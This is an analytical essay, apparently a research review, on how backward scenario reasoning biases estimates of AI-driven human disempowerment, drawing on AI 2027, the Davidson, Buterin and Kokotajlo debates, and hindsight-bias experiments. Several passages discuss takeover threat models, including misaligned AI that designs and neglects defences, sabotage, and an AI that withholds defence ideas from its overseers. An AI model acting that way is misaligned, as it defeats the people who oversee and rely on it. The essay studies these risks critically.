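*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) reports two studies that come closer to the form of backward scenario reasoning, though their scenarios are not about human disempowerment. People spent six or seven minutes writing about their own lives as if something had gone wrong. An AI system wrote a personalised opening and suggested ways to continue. The 1,007 people in the first study imagined that cuts to the funding of medical training had led to a 14-month wait for a specialist. The 894 people in the second imagined that a cyberattack had disabled satellites.

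Both studies had two control groups. One read a story by an expert on the same topic, and the other used the writing system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. Writing the personal story made the problem feel closer than reading the expert's did, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first study and 0.38 in the second. It also increased support for satellite cybersecurity by 0.54 standard deviations compared with reading the expert's story, on a measure combining its importance, spending on it and willingness to oppose cuts. The effect on support for science funding was much weaker.

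Ashkinaze and colleagues measured closeness, including whether people could imagine the effects and found the issue relevant to their lives, but did not ask how likely the events were. People can imagine a house fire and find the risk relevant without expecting one. The stories also moved from the event to its consequences, so people imagined an outcome without having to explain what had caused it. Some complained that the satellite story never showed how an attack would produce the disruption. The earlier experiments suggest that picturing an outcome without explaining it has only a small effect on probability estimates, so the large rise in closeness is a poor guide to how the stories would change those estimates.

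Familiarity with the topic mattered here too. Among people who knew little about science funding, the personal story increased closeness by 0.55 standard deviations more than the expert's story did, compared with 0.16 among everyone else. The personal story changed policy attitudes only in the first group. Because the researchers assigned people to the tasks at random, this is stronger evidence than the Harvard survey provides that newcomers are easier to influence. However, the effects were on closeness and attitudes, not on probability estimates.

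A frightening story can also make people doubt it. Of the 78 substantive criticisms of the satellite exercise, 29 were that the scenario was implausible, and one participant called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Specific details helped people picture a scenario but also gave them more to object to. For example, the 14-month wait came up often in both praise and criticism of the first exercise. An account of disempowerment that details what happens to every institution could raise similar doubts.

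Vivid writing increases concern about AI. In an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, participants read a short story about one AI risk, such as deepfakes or the design of chemical weapons. Their concern rose whichever story they read, and it rose more when the story followed one victim than when it gave statistics. Everyone read a story, so the general rise has no control group, but the two kinds of story can be fairly compared. The researchers didn't measure how probable participants thought the risks were. A reader may reasonably care more about a danger after reading about someone it has hurt, without thinking it any more common.

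### The dispute over AI 2027

*AI 2027* describes, almost month by month, how AI systems take over AI research and, in the darker of its two endings, replace humanity. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that it relies on storytelling where it should forecast. He says it never explains how each generation of AI produces a much better one, and fills the gaps with scenes of worried politicians. He also points out that the appendix is more cautious than the story. Of its forecasts for when AI will code better than any human, only one gives 2027 at least a 50% chance, and all of them allow for much later dates.

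Marcus compares the appeal of *AI 2027* to the Linda problem, Kahneman and Tversky's best-known example of the conjunction fallacy. He has no data on how the story changed its readers' estimates, but there is good evidence that detailed stories can make people overestimate the probability of what they describe. Tetlock's experts gave inflated probabilities to several futures for Canada after working through a detailed story about each, even though they knew far more about Canada than most readers know about AI research.

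His own calculation is less convincing. He supposes that the story needs eight developments, each with a 5% chance and each independent of the others:

0.05⁸ ≈ 0.00000000004

That is about 1 chance in 26 billion. If each development had a 50% chance, it would be 1 in 256, and at 80% it would be about 17%. So the result depends almost entirely on the 5%, which Marcus chose as an illustration and described as generous. The developments also aren't independent, because AI that is very good at research would make most of the later steps more likely. Some of his doubts are also out of date. In 2025 he thought it unlikely that AI agents would soon be of real help in AI research, but by late 2026 they were writing most of the leading laboratories' code and doing a growing share of their research.

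Even with perfect inputs, the multiplication would give only the probability that the whole story comes true. Disempowerment could also happen later, more slowly or by another route, such as the ordinary competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A reader can therefore be sure that *AI 2027* is wrong in its details and still think disempowerment likely. Readers make an error when they raise their estimate because of details that have no bearing on it. For example, a scene in which the president begins to distrust the AI systems makes the story more gripping but is no evidence that such systems will exist.

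The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has since defended the method. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) argues that writing out what happens next exposes mistakes that stay hidden in an abstract proposal. Someone might suggest retraining workers whose jobs AI takes over, as governments have done with earlier technologies. Writing the story forces them to say which jobs those workers would move to, and why AI couldn't do those too. When the group drafted a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, they realised that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist yet, and had to add a crash programme to develop it.

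These examples show that a concrete scenario can reduce confidence as well as increase it, if the writer is willing to notice when the story doesn't work. But they all test plans for making things go well. Writers of disempowerment stories should face the same test, and have to explain why voters who are losing their incomes don't stop the process while they still can, and why politicians who want their votes don't help them. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies will use their growing wealth to influence politics and that countries which hold back will fall behind. A large part of the disagreement about disempowerment is over whether that answer is good enough, and a scenario that leaves the question out will seem more convincing than it should.

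AI Futures Project concedes several of the critics' points. It accepts that writers can become more confident while still being confused about parts of the story they glossed over. It also accepts that a scenario has to follow one path, and that interrupting the story to say the next event has a 38% chance of happening would be awkward. In a footnote, it adds that writing a scenario in painstaking detail may lead people to overestimate its likelihood, because it becomes easier to imagine than the scenarios they haven't written. Both sides therefore agree that the bias is a danger, but they disagree about whether what people learn from the exercise is worth the risk.

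### When a higher estimate could be a correction

People may underestimate the chance of human disempowerment before they start reasoning back from it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that we find it hard to see how much our influence depends on being needed, because nobody has ever lived in a society that didn't need people. Kahneman and Tversky suggested that people underestimate slow changes because such changes make poor stories. Duvenaud complains that most economists still build models in which machines complement human labour, as though anything else were unimaginable. If these claims are right, working through how disempowerment could happen would bring a low estimate closer to the truth.

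The satellite study offers some support. About 35% of the comments on what had worked well described discovering an unnoticed dependence or weakness, often that people could no longer pay for anything without a card or a phone. They had learned these facts about their own lives from an imaginary attack. In the same way, someone reasoning back from disempowerment might consider for the first time that a government's need for taxpayers and soldiers protects their rights. If that is true, they have a reason to raise their estimate of how likely disempowerment is.

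They would still need to judge how much to raise it, and that depends on whether there is a fallback as well as on the weakness they found. Someone who learns that shops can't take cards without satellites should also find out whether the shops could take cash. An exercise that begins with the disaster gives people little reason to look for fallbacks.

Newcomers change their minds most, which could be because they have the most to learn or because they have the fewest settled opinions to protect them from a one-sided case. The Harvard survey provides better evidence. If the arguments correct an error that lasts until people hear them, those who had already heard a great deal about them should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers, but they did not. After the event, the newcomers tended to give higher estimates than the people who knew the subject well, not merely similar ones.

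That suggests some of the newcomers' rise was an overreaction, or that it would fade. The evidence is weak, because only 15 people had heard just a little about the subject before, and the people who already knew it well may have differed in other ways. They might have looked into AI risk because they were sceptical of it. A follow-up survey a few months later would have helped show whether the newcomers' estimates stayed high.

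History could provide a stronger test. Duvenaud told Wiblin that he and others were trying to train a language model only on text written before about 1930, so they could check its predictions against what happened later. Researchers could give such a model many slow social changes, some that came about by 1960 and some that never did, and have it reason back from each one before estimating its probability. If reasoning back raised its estimates more for the changes that happened, the exercise would have uncovered something true, but if it raised them just as much for the others, it would only have inflated belief. People might not respond as the model does, but researchers could at least check the model's answers, which they can't yet do with a survey about disempowerment.

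The argument that people underestimate the likelihood of what they have never pictured also applies to better futures. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a compelling picture of how very capable AI could become part of society while people keep meaningful influence. If the argument is right, people may underestimate the likelihood of that future too, and explaining disempowerment would correct only their underestimate of disempowerment.

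## Does starting from the end state hide other futures?

Working back from an end state does hide other futures, because the search finds only paths that arrive there. It can show what disempowerment would require, but not how often the same early steps lead somewhere else. Someone who overlooks how events could leave a path will overestimate the chance of disempowerment, but someone who stops looking after finding one path may underestimate it.

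### What a backward search leaves out

Social scientists call a similar mistake selecting on the dependent variable: choosing cases by their outcome and then looking for causes. Someone who studies only revolutions may find food shortages before nearly all of them and conclude that shortages cause revolutions. To check, they would also have to look at countries that had shortages but no revolution. Disempowerment has no past cases of either kind, so a person working backward has to imagine them, and imagines only the ones that end in disempowerment.

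An invented example shows what starting from the end state leaves out. Suppose one path to disempowerment has four steps. Each step has a probability, given that the earlier steps have happened, and an exit, which is what happens instead if the step fails.

| Step | Chance of the step | Exit | Chance of leaving by this exit | Chance of still being on the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labour loses its bargaining power | 60% | Employers still need workers, who can strike or quit | 40% | 60% |
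| Governments stop depending on citizens | 50% | Governments still need people's taxes, votes or military service | 30% | 30% |
| Political correction fails | 40% | Voters, courts or protesters win back people's influence | 18% | 12% |
| The change becomes irreversible | 50% | People regain their influence later | 6% | 6% |

The probability of the whole path is:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 6%

In 1,000 imaginary histories with these odds, labour loses its bargaining power in 600. Disempowerment follows in 60 of those, and the other 540 avoid it at a later step. Someone who reasons back from disempowerment sees only the 60. Because labour lost its bargaining power in all of them, that person may well conclude that this was the decisive step.

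Working backward may also inflate the individual steps. A person who has assumed the end state has in effect assumed that each step happened, and the facts that fit may start to look more relevant, as they did to Fischhoff's students. If this hindsight-like thinking adds 15 percentage points to every step, the path's probability becomes:

0.75 × 0.65 × 0.55 × 0.65 ≈ 17%

The estimate has nearly tripled, though none of the four numbers looks absurd. Few people would object to a 55% chance that political correction fails, even if the right figure was 40%. That 15-point rise is larger than the average in Fischhoff's first experiment, which was about 11 points. A rise of 11 points at each step would give an estimate of about 13%.

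The experiments asked about whole outcomes, so nobody seems to have tested whether people overestimate the probability of every step in this way. Going step by step could even lower some people's estimates, because anyone prone to the conjunction fallacy would have to notice that each extra step makes the path less likely.

### When the search stops too soon

Now suppose that there are three independent paths to disempowerment, each with a probability of 6%. The chance that at least one of them happens is:

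1 − 0.94³ ≈ 17%

Someone who found only one of these paths, and judged its probability perfectly, would answer 6% when the correct answer is 17%. This error is as large as the one from the inflated steps but in the opposite direction, so a person who made both mistakes would get the right answer by luck.

Real paths are unlikely to be independent, because they share causes such as competition between companies. If all three paths begin with labour losing its bargaining power, which has a 60% chance of happening, and each then has a separate 10% chance of reaching the end, the total probability is still about 16%. But if they share the first three steps and differ only in how the change becomes irreversible, the total is 10.5%. Adding paths that share most of their steps therefore raises the total much less than adding paths that share few.

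Starting from the end state doesn't cause this underestimate, because a person who starts there can keep asking how else it could have come about. But it is hard to know when to stop asking, because people aren't good at noticing which possibilities a list has left out, as the study of reasons why a car might not start showed.

Commenters on Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, discussed how many paths could lead to disempowerment. One called the paper's outlook "indefinite pessimism". Misalignment, meaning that AI pursues goals its makers didn't intend, is a definite reason to expect trouble, so people can doubt whether it will happen. Gradual disempowerment is vaguer about what goes wrong, and the commenter thought this made it a more robust reason for concern. Someone replied by comparing this to chess, where a novice can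 predict that a master will win but not how.

The comparison with chess is weaker than it sounds, because a chess master deliberately closes off the novice's ways out. On the gradual account, nobody has to be trying to disempower anyone, so a way out stays open unless competition happens to close it. Having many paths to disempowerment does raise its total probability, but each path still has ways out. Someone who counts only the paths repeats the original mistake of overlooking other futures, now across many paths instead of one.

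### Does an explanation crowd out the alternatives?

The selection problem would mislead even an unbiased person who treated the paths they had found as a fair sample. Psychologists have also studied whether having an explanation for one outcome makes it harder to think of others.

Munnich and colleagues cite a 1995 study in which Wong gave people descriptions of 12 studies of teaching methods, each with either the real result or its opposite, and with or without an explanation. Explanations made the results seem more obvious. Munnich and colleagues also cite work by Maguire and colleagues on surprising events, such as someone oversleeping on an important day. People who were given a plausible cause, such as a power cut that stopped the alarm, were less surprised than people who had to think of one themselves. If that applies to future events, reading somebody else's account of disempowerment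 could make it seem more natural than writing one's own account would.

An explanation doesn't make a result seem more obvious to everyone. Masnick and Zimmerman (2007), in *Bias in Evaluating Research that Confirms or Disconfirms Prior Belief*, asked 94 undergraduates whether direct instruction or discovery learning works better. The students then read about an experiment whose results favoured one or the other. An explanation made the result seem more obvious to students who already agreed with it and less obvious to those who didn't. Without an explanation, the two groups' ratings were similar. The students also thought better of the experiment's methods after it confirmed their view, and worse of them after it didn't. Someone sceptical of disempowerment may therefore find it less obvious after reading an explanation of it.

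A result can seem obvious without making other results harder to imagine. Munnich and colleagues tested for that difficulty more directly and found little evidence of it. They had everyone explain how each study could have come out differently and rate how hard that was. They expected people who knew the real result to find it harder, and people who had also read an explanation to find it hardest. Among the online workers, the differences were significant for two of the four findings, but there the people who did not know the result found it hardest. Among the students, the averages were in the predicted direction, but none of the differences was significant.

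All three groups of online workers also gave much the same explanations. When asked why older people might remember more of a crime scene than younger ones, they mostly mentioned attention, experience and brain development. Those who had learned the real result and explained it wrote the shortest alternatives, so they may have tried less hard.

These people could think of alternatives once a researcher told them to, but backward exercises usually don't include that instruction. Brockbank and Walker (2022), in *Explanation impacts hypothesis generation, but not evaluation, during learning*, similarly found that explaining changed which hypotheses people came up with but not how they evaluated them. Their experiments concerned learning, not forecasting, but if the same holds for reasoning about the future, someone explaining disempowerment may fail to think of ways to avoid it, yet might judge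 them fairly if another person pointed them out.

### The Cuban missile crisis

Experts can also overlook other possible outcomes once they have a good explanation for what happened. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2017, first published in 2001) studied professional observers of world politics. Experts who were strongly committed to a general theory and liked to settle on an explanation were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way. This correlation fits the idea that explaining an outcome makes others seem less possible, but it doesn't show that the theories caused the rejection.

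The two researchers then tried to draw experts' attention back to the other outcomes. In October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, but the crisis ended peacefully. Experts estimated how likely peaceful and more violent endings had been at successive points in the crisis. When they judged all violent endings together, their probabilities for peace and violence added up to only slightly more than 100%. When they judged specific kinds of violence separately, such as fighting confined to Cuba or a nuclear exchange, the total rose well above 100%.

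So asking about the alternatives one at a time did make experts notice them, but it also led experts to overestimate their probability. Lebow (2023) argues in *Facing Nuclear War* that careful study of how the crisis could have gone shows a higher risk of runaway escalation than people generally assume. If so, experts who judged the violent endings as a group had underestimated their probability, and part of the increase corrected that error.

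People who reason back from disempowerment also tend to lump together the ways it could be stopped. Support theory predicts that they will give "something might stop it" less probability than they would give strikes, court rulings, elections and treaties in total if they considered each one separately. But someone who goes through a long list of possible rescues could give them probabilities that add up to more than 100%, and conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

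### Exits from gradual disempowerment

Davidson's critique describes several points where the path in the example could lead away from disempowerment. One comes right after labour loses its bargaining power. Davidson accepts that AI could make wages disappear, but points out that people who own shares or other capital would still have an income. AI systems could invest for them, and governments could tax the machines' earnings.

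Kulveit replied that property rights, like taxes, work only if a state enforces them. Another commenter said this would matter more than it does now, because a worker who loses their savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. They added that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way, at the time, to invest in the leading private AI companies. Davidson answered that plenty of people own capital and wouldn't need the state to redistribute anything. The replies do establish that this exit leads back to the next step on the path, since share ownership may not protect citizens for long if governments stop caring about them.

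Another way to avoid disempowerment depends on the leaders of the main AI powers and companies. Davidson can't see how they would lose control if they had truthful AI advisers, because the advisers would warn them and there would be few enough leaders to strike a deal. His critics doubt it would be so easy, since leaders often appoint bad advisers today. The leaders would also have to agree on how to split the gains from cooperating, and there's no obviously right way to do that. Some might even accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI then does as it pleases.

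Kulveit offered the British monarchy as an example of formal power that no longer means much, even though officials still act in the king's name. A commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they had seen what happened to them. This matters for the exits because an open struggle gives people a chance to resist that a slow drift might not, although the kings had that chance and still lost.

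Finally, Davidson argues that people may escape disempowerment because a slow process gives them time to see the damage build up and respond to it, with AI to help them. One of the paper's authors is less hopeful, and thinks competition over AI is already doing damage that nobody is stopping.

Davidson expects many of these exits to end in extreme concentration of power, with a small group of people in charge of everything. He guesses that this outcome and a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI are each about ten times as likely as the disempowerment of all humans in a world that has solved the technical problem of alignment. A group that works back only from the disempowerment of everyone could therefore overlook a dictatorship that is more likely and nearly as bad for most people. Whether such a dictatorship counts as human disempowerment is partly a matter of definition, because most people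 would have lost their influence but a few would have more than ever.

Davidson also wrote out the best case he could for the view he was criticizing. In one part of it, countries want to coordinate but can't verify each other's AI. A country could use its own AI to check a rival's, but that would require inspecting the rival AI's code and training data, and the rival won't allow this because it can't trust the inspector either. He wrote that the case was more convincing than he had expected, though he still didn't think the threat was large.

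We can't tell from one person's notes whether this was the explanation effect acting on a sceptic or a thoughtful person finding a good argument. Davidson's view moved only a little, perhaps because he had already set out his objections and so had them in mind as he wrote.

### The defences missing from AI 2027

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that in the scenario's darker ending the leading AI gains enormous powers while everybody else's defences stay roughly the same. Yet in the same scenario, medicine can cure cancer and even ageing by 2029. He asks why a world that can do this would be helpless a year later, when the AI releases quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities.

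Buterin estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, immediate detection of infections by 3, and a modest boost to people's immune systems by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so these defences would bring the number down to about one or less, at which point an outbreak stops growing. An engineered disease could be worse than measles, but Buterin doesn't need the defence to be perfect, because a good chance that the attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already has a strong position to lose.

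He also thinks software defenders will eventually have the advantage, because they can use AI to find the flaws in their code before releasing it. He would protect people from manipulation by giving them AI systems that run on their own devices and act in their interests.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025), one of the scenario's writers, replied that Buterin's loyal assistants can't be built in the dark ending because nobody has worked out how to make an AI loyal to anyone. He argued that power has also become too concentrated by then. If the only very capable systems are misaligned, they will design the defences and can neglect any that would stop them. Even an aligned rival might lose if it were six months behind.

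Davidson, who also joined this discussion, thought six months would matter little because new factories and equipment take years to build. To check for sabotage, he suggested that staff ask the AI for the 50 most promising defences and have human experts draw up their own list. If the AI had missed an excellent idea, that would be suspicious. Kokotajlo doubted that people inside the company would ever agree on what counted as suspicious, but accepted that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI.

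So the disagreement is mostly about an earlier branch, whether humans have a capable AI on their side. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defence works 70% of the time if they do and 5% of the time if they don't. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of having such an AI should put the chance of a successful defence at 37.5%. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of having one should put it at 11.5%. Buterin and Kokotajlo could agree completely about how the defences work and still have estimates that differ this much.

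A story's early assumptions can therefore rule out later chances to avoid its ending, and a reader who looks only at the last scene won't see where that happened. Kokotajlo said that reality would probably be messier than the *AI 2027* scenario, and that its writers had been under pressure to keep it simple and short. *AI 2027* runs forward, so stories that work backward aren't the only ones that leave out other futures. Any single detailed story does, and even one with two endings has room for very few.

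### Necessary conditions and places to intervene

A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome can't happen without it, and sufficient if the outcome always follows. Every step in the invented example is necessary for that path, but none is sufficient. Working backward is a good way to look for necessary conditions, because it starts with cases of the outcome and looks for what they have in common. It can't establish that a condition is sufficient, because that requires looking for cases where the condition held but the outcome didn't follow, and working backward leaves those cases out.

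Necessary conditions are the more useful kind for people who want to prevent disempowerment, because removing one blocks the path. In the example, halving the chance of any step halves the path's probability. This also holds if the probability of every step is overestimated, so a group can learn where to intervene even when its estimate of the total is far too high. It would still need a decent estimate to decide how much to spend.

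Some interventions do more than others because they make several paths less likely. The three paths that began with labour losing its bargaining power had a total probability of about 16%. Halving the chance of that shared step lowers the total to about 8%, while halving the chance of the later steps in only one path lowers it to about 14%. Knowing which conditions all the paths share, and which belong only to the path that came to mind first, therefore helps in choosing an intervention.

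We can test whether a condition is necessary by looking for a path to disempowerment without it. Disempowerment by sudden force wouldn't require labour to lose its bargaining power first. Neither would a voluntary handover, in which people deliberately build AI systems that seek power and then give them power, a possibility that worries one of the paper's authors. Someone who had found only the economic path might think disempowerment always requires that loss, and feel safe as long as people had jobs.

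Participants in the discussion of Davidson's critique proposed a broader condition. One argued that if people stayed economically indispensable, even serious misalignment might not end in catastrophe. Another agreed and added that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large part of their population. But the Khmer Rouge depended on Cambodians' labour and still killed a large share of them in the 1970s. Being needed seems to make the worst outcomes less likely, but it doesn't rule them out.

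Buterin also reasons partly backward, from a future in which the defences held. He identifies three preconditions. Local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to disable every place's defences at once by hacking, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. The selection problem applies here too, because a world could meet all three conditions and still lose. Kokotajlo challenged him to write out the whole story, including the point where it departs from *AI 2027*, and predicted that Buterin would struggle to say who builds the defences in time.

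But the preconditions do show where people have a choice. Buterin calls the leading AI's advantage over everyone else "a knob whose position is very much up for debate". For example, governments modernising their police and public-health systems can buy everything from one supplier or use locally developed, open-source technology. They can decide this now, without first agreeing whether the probability of disempowerment is 6% or 17%.

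## What reduces these effects, and at what cost?

The best-tested remedy is counterexplanation, in which people also explain a second, plausible outcome. In three American experiments, this brought their estimates back to roughly what they would have been without any explanation. Telling people to be fair helps less. Counterexplanation fails when people find the alternative far-fetched, and it may fail when they have to produce many alternatives. It can also lead people to overestimate the probability of the alternatives. Nobody appears to have tried it on human disempowerment, so a workshop on that subject has to combine tested steps with educated guesses.

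### Asking for fairness and asking for the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared two ways of correcting biased judgement. They told some people to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and got others to consider the opposite of what they believed, either by asking them to or by giving them material that made the opposite more obvious. Considering the opposite corrected more of the bias in both experiments, one on how people weigh new evidence on social issues and the other on how they test an impression of someone's personality. A wish to please the researchers can't easily explain this, because the instruction to be fair made it more obvious what the researchers wanted.

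Telling people to be fair does little, perhaps because they still don't know what they have overlooked. Money doesn't seem to help much either. Hirt and Markman cite a 1991 review by Arkes, which found that rewarding people for accuracy does not improve it.

Accountability looks more promising. In a 1995 study by Schuette and Fazio, people who expected the researchers to compare their judgements with an expert panel's, and expected to justify them to other participants, did not show the usual tendency to favour evidence that supports an existing opinion. That bias is different from the explanation effect, though. The audience probably matters too, because a high estimate may be the easiest one to defend to people who work on AI risk.

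Considering alternatives also helps professionals. Roese and Vohs describe a 1988 study in which physicians read about a patient's symptoms and learned the correct diagnosis. Those who gave a reason why each candidate diagnosis might be true showed less hindsight bias, but still some. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) studied anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number someone has mentioned. The number had less influence on experts who listed arguments against it.

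### Why a second explanation helps

Hirt and Markman tested three possible reasons why counterexplanation works. People might split the difference between the two outcomes they have explained. Explaining both might confuse them so much that they choose the middle of the scale. Or they might realise that the result is harder to predict than they thought, and start considering other outcomes, including ones nobody has mentioned. All three accounts can predict much the same answer when there are only two possible outcomes, so Hirt and Markman used questions with more than two.

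In the first experiment, 307 Indiana University students did a version of the firefighter task. Each firefighter had given two risky and two cautious answers, so the cases supported no link between risk-taking and success. Some students explained either why risk-takers might do better, why they might do worse, or why risk-taking might make no difference. Others explained two of these in turn, and a control group explained none. Everyone then rated the true relationship from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive).

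The control group averaged 8.24. Students who explained only a negative relationship averaged 5.87, and those who explained only a positive one averaged 10.12. After students gave two explanations, the group averages were all between 8.24 and 8.93, regardless of which pair they explained or in what order.

Students can't have produced that pattern by averaging the effects of their two explanations. If they had, those who explained "negative" and "no relationship" would have averaged near 7.0, and those who explained "positive" and "no relationship" near 9.1, but all of these groups averaged between 8.2 and 8.6. Confusion doesn't explain the pattern either, because the averages were significantly above the midpoint of 7 and the students were as confident as everybody else.

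The students' written reasons support the third account. Students who had explained one relationship mentioned 1.29 possible relationships on average, compared with 1.58 for those who had explained two and 1.55 for the control group. Those who had explained two were as likely to mention a relationship they had not explained as one they had. So explaining a second relationship seems to have restored the usual range of possibilities people consider, without widening it.

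In the second experiment, 548 students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison read about an upcoming game between two fictional high-school football teams, Norwood and Medway. They explained a close or a convincing win by one team, and some then explained a second result, which could be another win by the same team. On a standardised scale of who would win and by how much, students who explained only a convincing Medway win differed by 0.98 from those who explained only a convincing Norwood win. The difference was 0.11 between students who explained both a close and a convincing Medway win and those who did the same for Norwood.

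Their memories were still lopsided. Of the facts they recalled that favoured one side, 69% favoured Medway after two Medway wins, compared with 56% after two Norwood wins. This is a problem for the availability account, because people's predictions recovered even though the facts that came to mind were still skewed.

The result suggests that someone who has explained a slow slide into disempowerment could undo the effect by explaining a fast one. But before the second explanation, the researchers reminded students that the game was still undecided. In the first experiment, they had likewise pointed out that other relationships were possible. No group received the reminder without the second task, so the reminder may have contributed to the result. Explaining a second route to disempowerment could also make disempowerment seem more likely.

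### The alternative has to be plausible

In the third experiment, participants received no such reminder before the second explanation. In May and June 1993, 115 paid volunteers who followed baseball read reports on the seven teams in one division of the American major leagues. Everyone outside the control group explained how the Montreal Expos might finish first. Four groups then explained how another team might finish first: the St Louis Cardinals, the Chicago Cubs, the Florida Marlins or a team of their own choice. The Marlins were in their first season, and the control group expected them to come last.

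| What people explained | Average probability that the Expos would finish first |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.9% |
| Expos | 68.6% |
| Expos, then Cardinals | 45.3% |
| Expos, then Cubs | 51.4% |
| Expos, then a team of their choice | 45.1% |
| Expos, then Marlins | 64.5% |

Explaining why the Expos would win raised people's estimate of that outcome's probability by 23 points, about twice the rise in the football study with Notre Dame and Miami. The rise may have been larger because people had six rivals to neglect instead of one. Explaining a win by a second team as well removed nearly all of the rise, except when that team was the Marlins.

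People who explained a win by the Cardinals or the Cubs moved the Philadelphia Phillies up from about third place to second, although the researchers had not asked them about the Phillies. They did not rank the team whose win they had explained any higher. This is the best evidence that a second explanation gets people to consider the whole field. The Phillies were leading the division at the time and went on to win it, so the remedy also made people's rankings more accurate, though this is a single result.

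An estimate that returns to the control group's level may still be wrong. The control group gave the Expos about 46% and ranked the Phillies slightly above them. Participants weren't asked for the Phillies' probability, but if they also put it at about 46%, they left only 8% for the other five teams. They may have been neglecting most of the field even without explaining an outcome.

The remedy may also remove justified changes in belief. Explaining an Expos win might have made someone notice a real strength in the team. The second explanation brought averages back to the starting point, so it may have erased that learning along with the bias. People who start out underestimating the chance of disempowerment could lose a justified correction in the same way.

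Hirt and Markman think that people who struggle to explain a second outcome become convinced that the first has no serious rival. Across the groups that explained a win by a second team, the less likely people thought that team was to win, the higher they rated the Expos. But also explaining a win by the Marlins, an implausible alternative, neither lowered nor raised people's confidence in the Expos compared with explaining an Expos win alone.

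This is a problem for a workshop on disempowerment, since Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a compelling picture of people keeping their influence alongside very capable AI. An optimistic scenario that participants find implausible would probably work no better than the Marlins alternative did in the baseball experiment. Letting participants choose their own alternative is safer, because it worked as well as assigning one in that experiment and few people will choose a future they can't take seriously.

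### Asking for too many alternatives

Asking participants for too many alternatives can make hindsight bias worse, as Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) reported in *When Debiasing Backfires*. In their main experiment, 79 students read Fischhoff's account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas. Students who did not know who had won gave the side they were asked about a 48% chance of winning. Those who knew that this side had won, and tried to answer as if they did not, gave it 58%. Among students who also knew the winner, the figure was 54% for those who first listed two ways the other side could have won and 68% for those who had to list ten.

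The students asked to list ten alternatives found it hard and averaged nearly nine. The researchers think the students took this difficulty as a sign that the war could hardly have gone differently. The 54% figure was not reliably lower than the 58% figure, so the experiment does not show that two is the right number of alternatives to ask for, though people often read it that way.

There is also reason to doubt the data. *Invalid data prompt retraction of another paper from psychologist Sanna* (Retraction Watch, 2012) reports that another researcher, Uri Simonsohn, raised concerns about Sanna's data in 2011. The University of North Carolina, where Sanna had done the research, formed a committee but never published its findings, and Sanna resigned from a later post in 2012. *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna* (Retraction Watch, 2013) counts eight retracted papers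 by January 2013. The eighth was about how feelings of ease affect judgements of the past, a topic very close to this one. It was withdrawn for invalid data, and Sanna took sole responsibility.

*When Debiasing Backfires* was not among the retracted papers. In Replication Index's *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021), the psychologist Uli Schimmack looked at nine effects from this and other unretracted papers by Sanna on the same theme. All nine were larger than one standard deviation, far above what other researchers usually find, and Schimmack advised leaving them out of future reviews. Norbert Schwarz, a co-author, replied that he had no reason to expect the hindsight results to fail to replicate, since they fit a large body of other work. He added that he was not present when Sanna ran the experiments.

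The same caution applies to the exam study by Sanna and Schwarz described earlier and to their 2003 paper, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*. In that paper, people who listed 12 ways that a football game or the 2000 American presidential election could have gone differently showed more hindsight bias, unless they attributed the difficulty of listing so many to their own lack of knowledge.

A study that did not involve Sanna gave a milder result. In *Using counter-explanation to limit analysts' forecast optimism*, Kadous, Krische and Sedor (2006) had financial analysts explain why managers' plans could fail. Analysts who gave a few reasons made less optimistic forecasts than analysts who gave none. Requiring many reasons removed this benefit, but there was no sign that it backfired. Roese and Vohs recommend two or three alternatives at most. Their advice rests partly on Sanna's work, but the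 analyst study gives it some independent support, and a short list also takes less time.

### Several futures and a total of 100%

Tetlock's experts also explained alternatives, and their probabilities for Canada's possible futures rose to a total of 158%. The baseball result seems to contradict this because the two studies measured different things. On a scale between two teams, or in a ranking of seven, people can't raise one outcome without lowering another. They could change the probability of an Expos win on its own, but Hirt and Markman did not ask for the probabilities of the other six teams.

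Both results can therefore hold at once. Suppose someone gives disempowerment a 40% probability and two other futures 25% each, for a total of 90%. After explaining the other two, they give disempowerment 30% and the others 45% each. Counterexplanation has lowered the probability of the focal outcome, as it did in the experiments, but the total has risen to 120%.

Organisers can make the estimates for all the futures add up to 100% by requiring people to keep to that total, or by dividing each estimate by the sum afterwards. People who must keep to the total have to decide which future should lose probability when another gains it, a comparison they otherwise skip.

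The rule doesn't correct the proportions, however, which depend on how the organiser divides up the list. Suppose a person gives disempowerment 30% and "people keep their influence" 90%, which scale to 25% and 75%. If the organiser then splits disempowerment into three routes, the person might give each route 15%, or 45% together, as support theory would predict. With the other future still at 90%, disempowerment now scales to 33%. Both sets of scaled numbers add up to 100%, so checking the total doesn't reveal the problem. Describing every future in about the same detail should help, and the list needs a line for "something else", since anything left off it gets no probability.

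### A procedure for a disempowerment workshop

The table shows how much evidence supports each step. "Tested" means an experiment found the step helped with another subject, because no step has been tried on disempowerment.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
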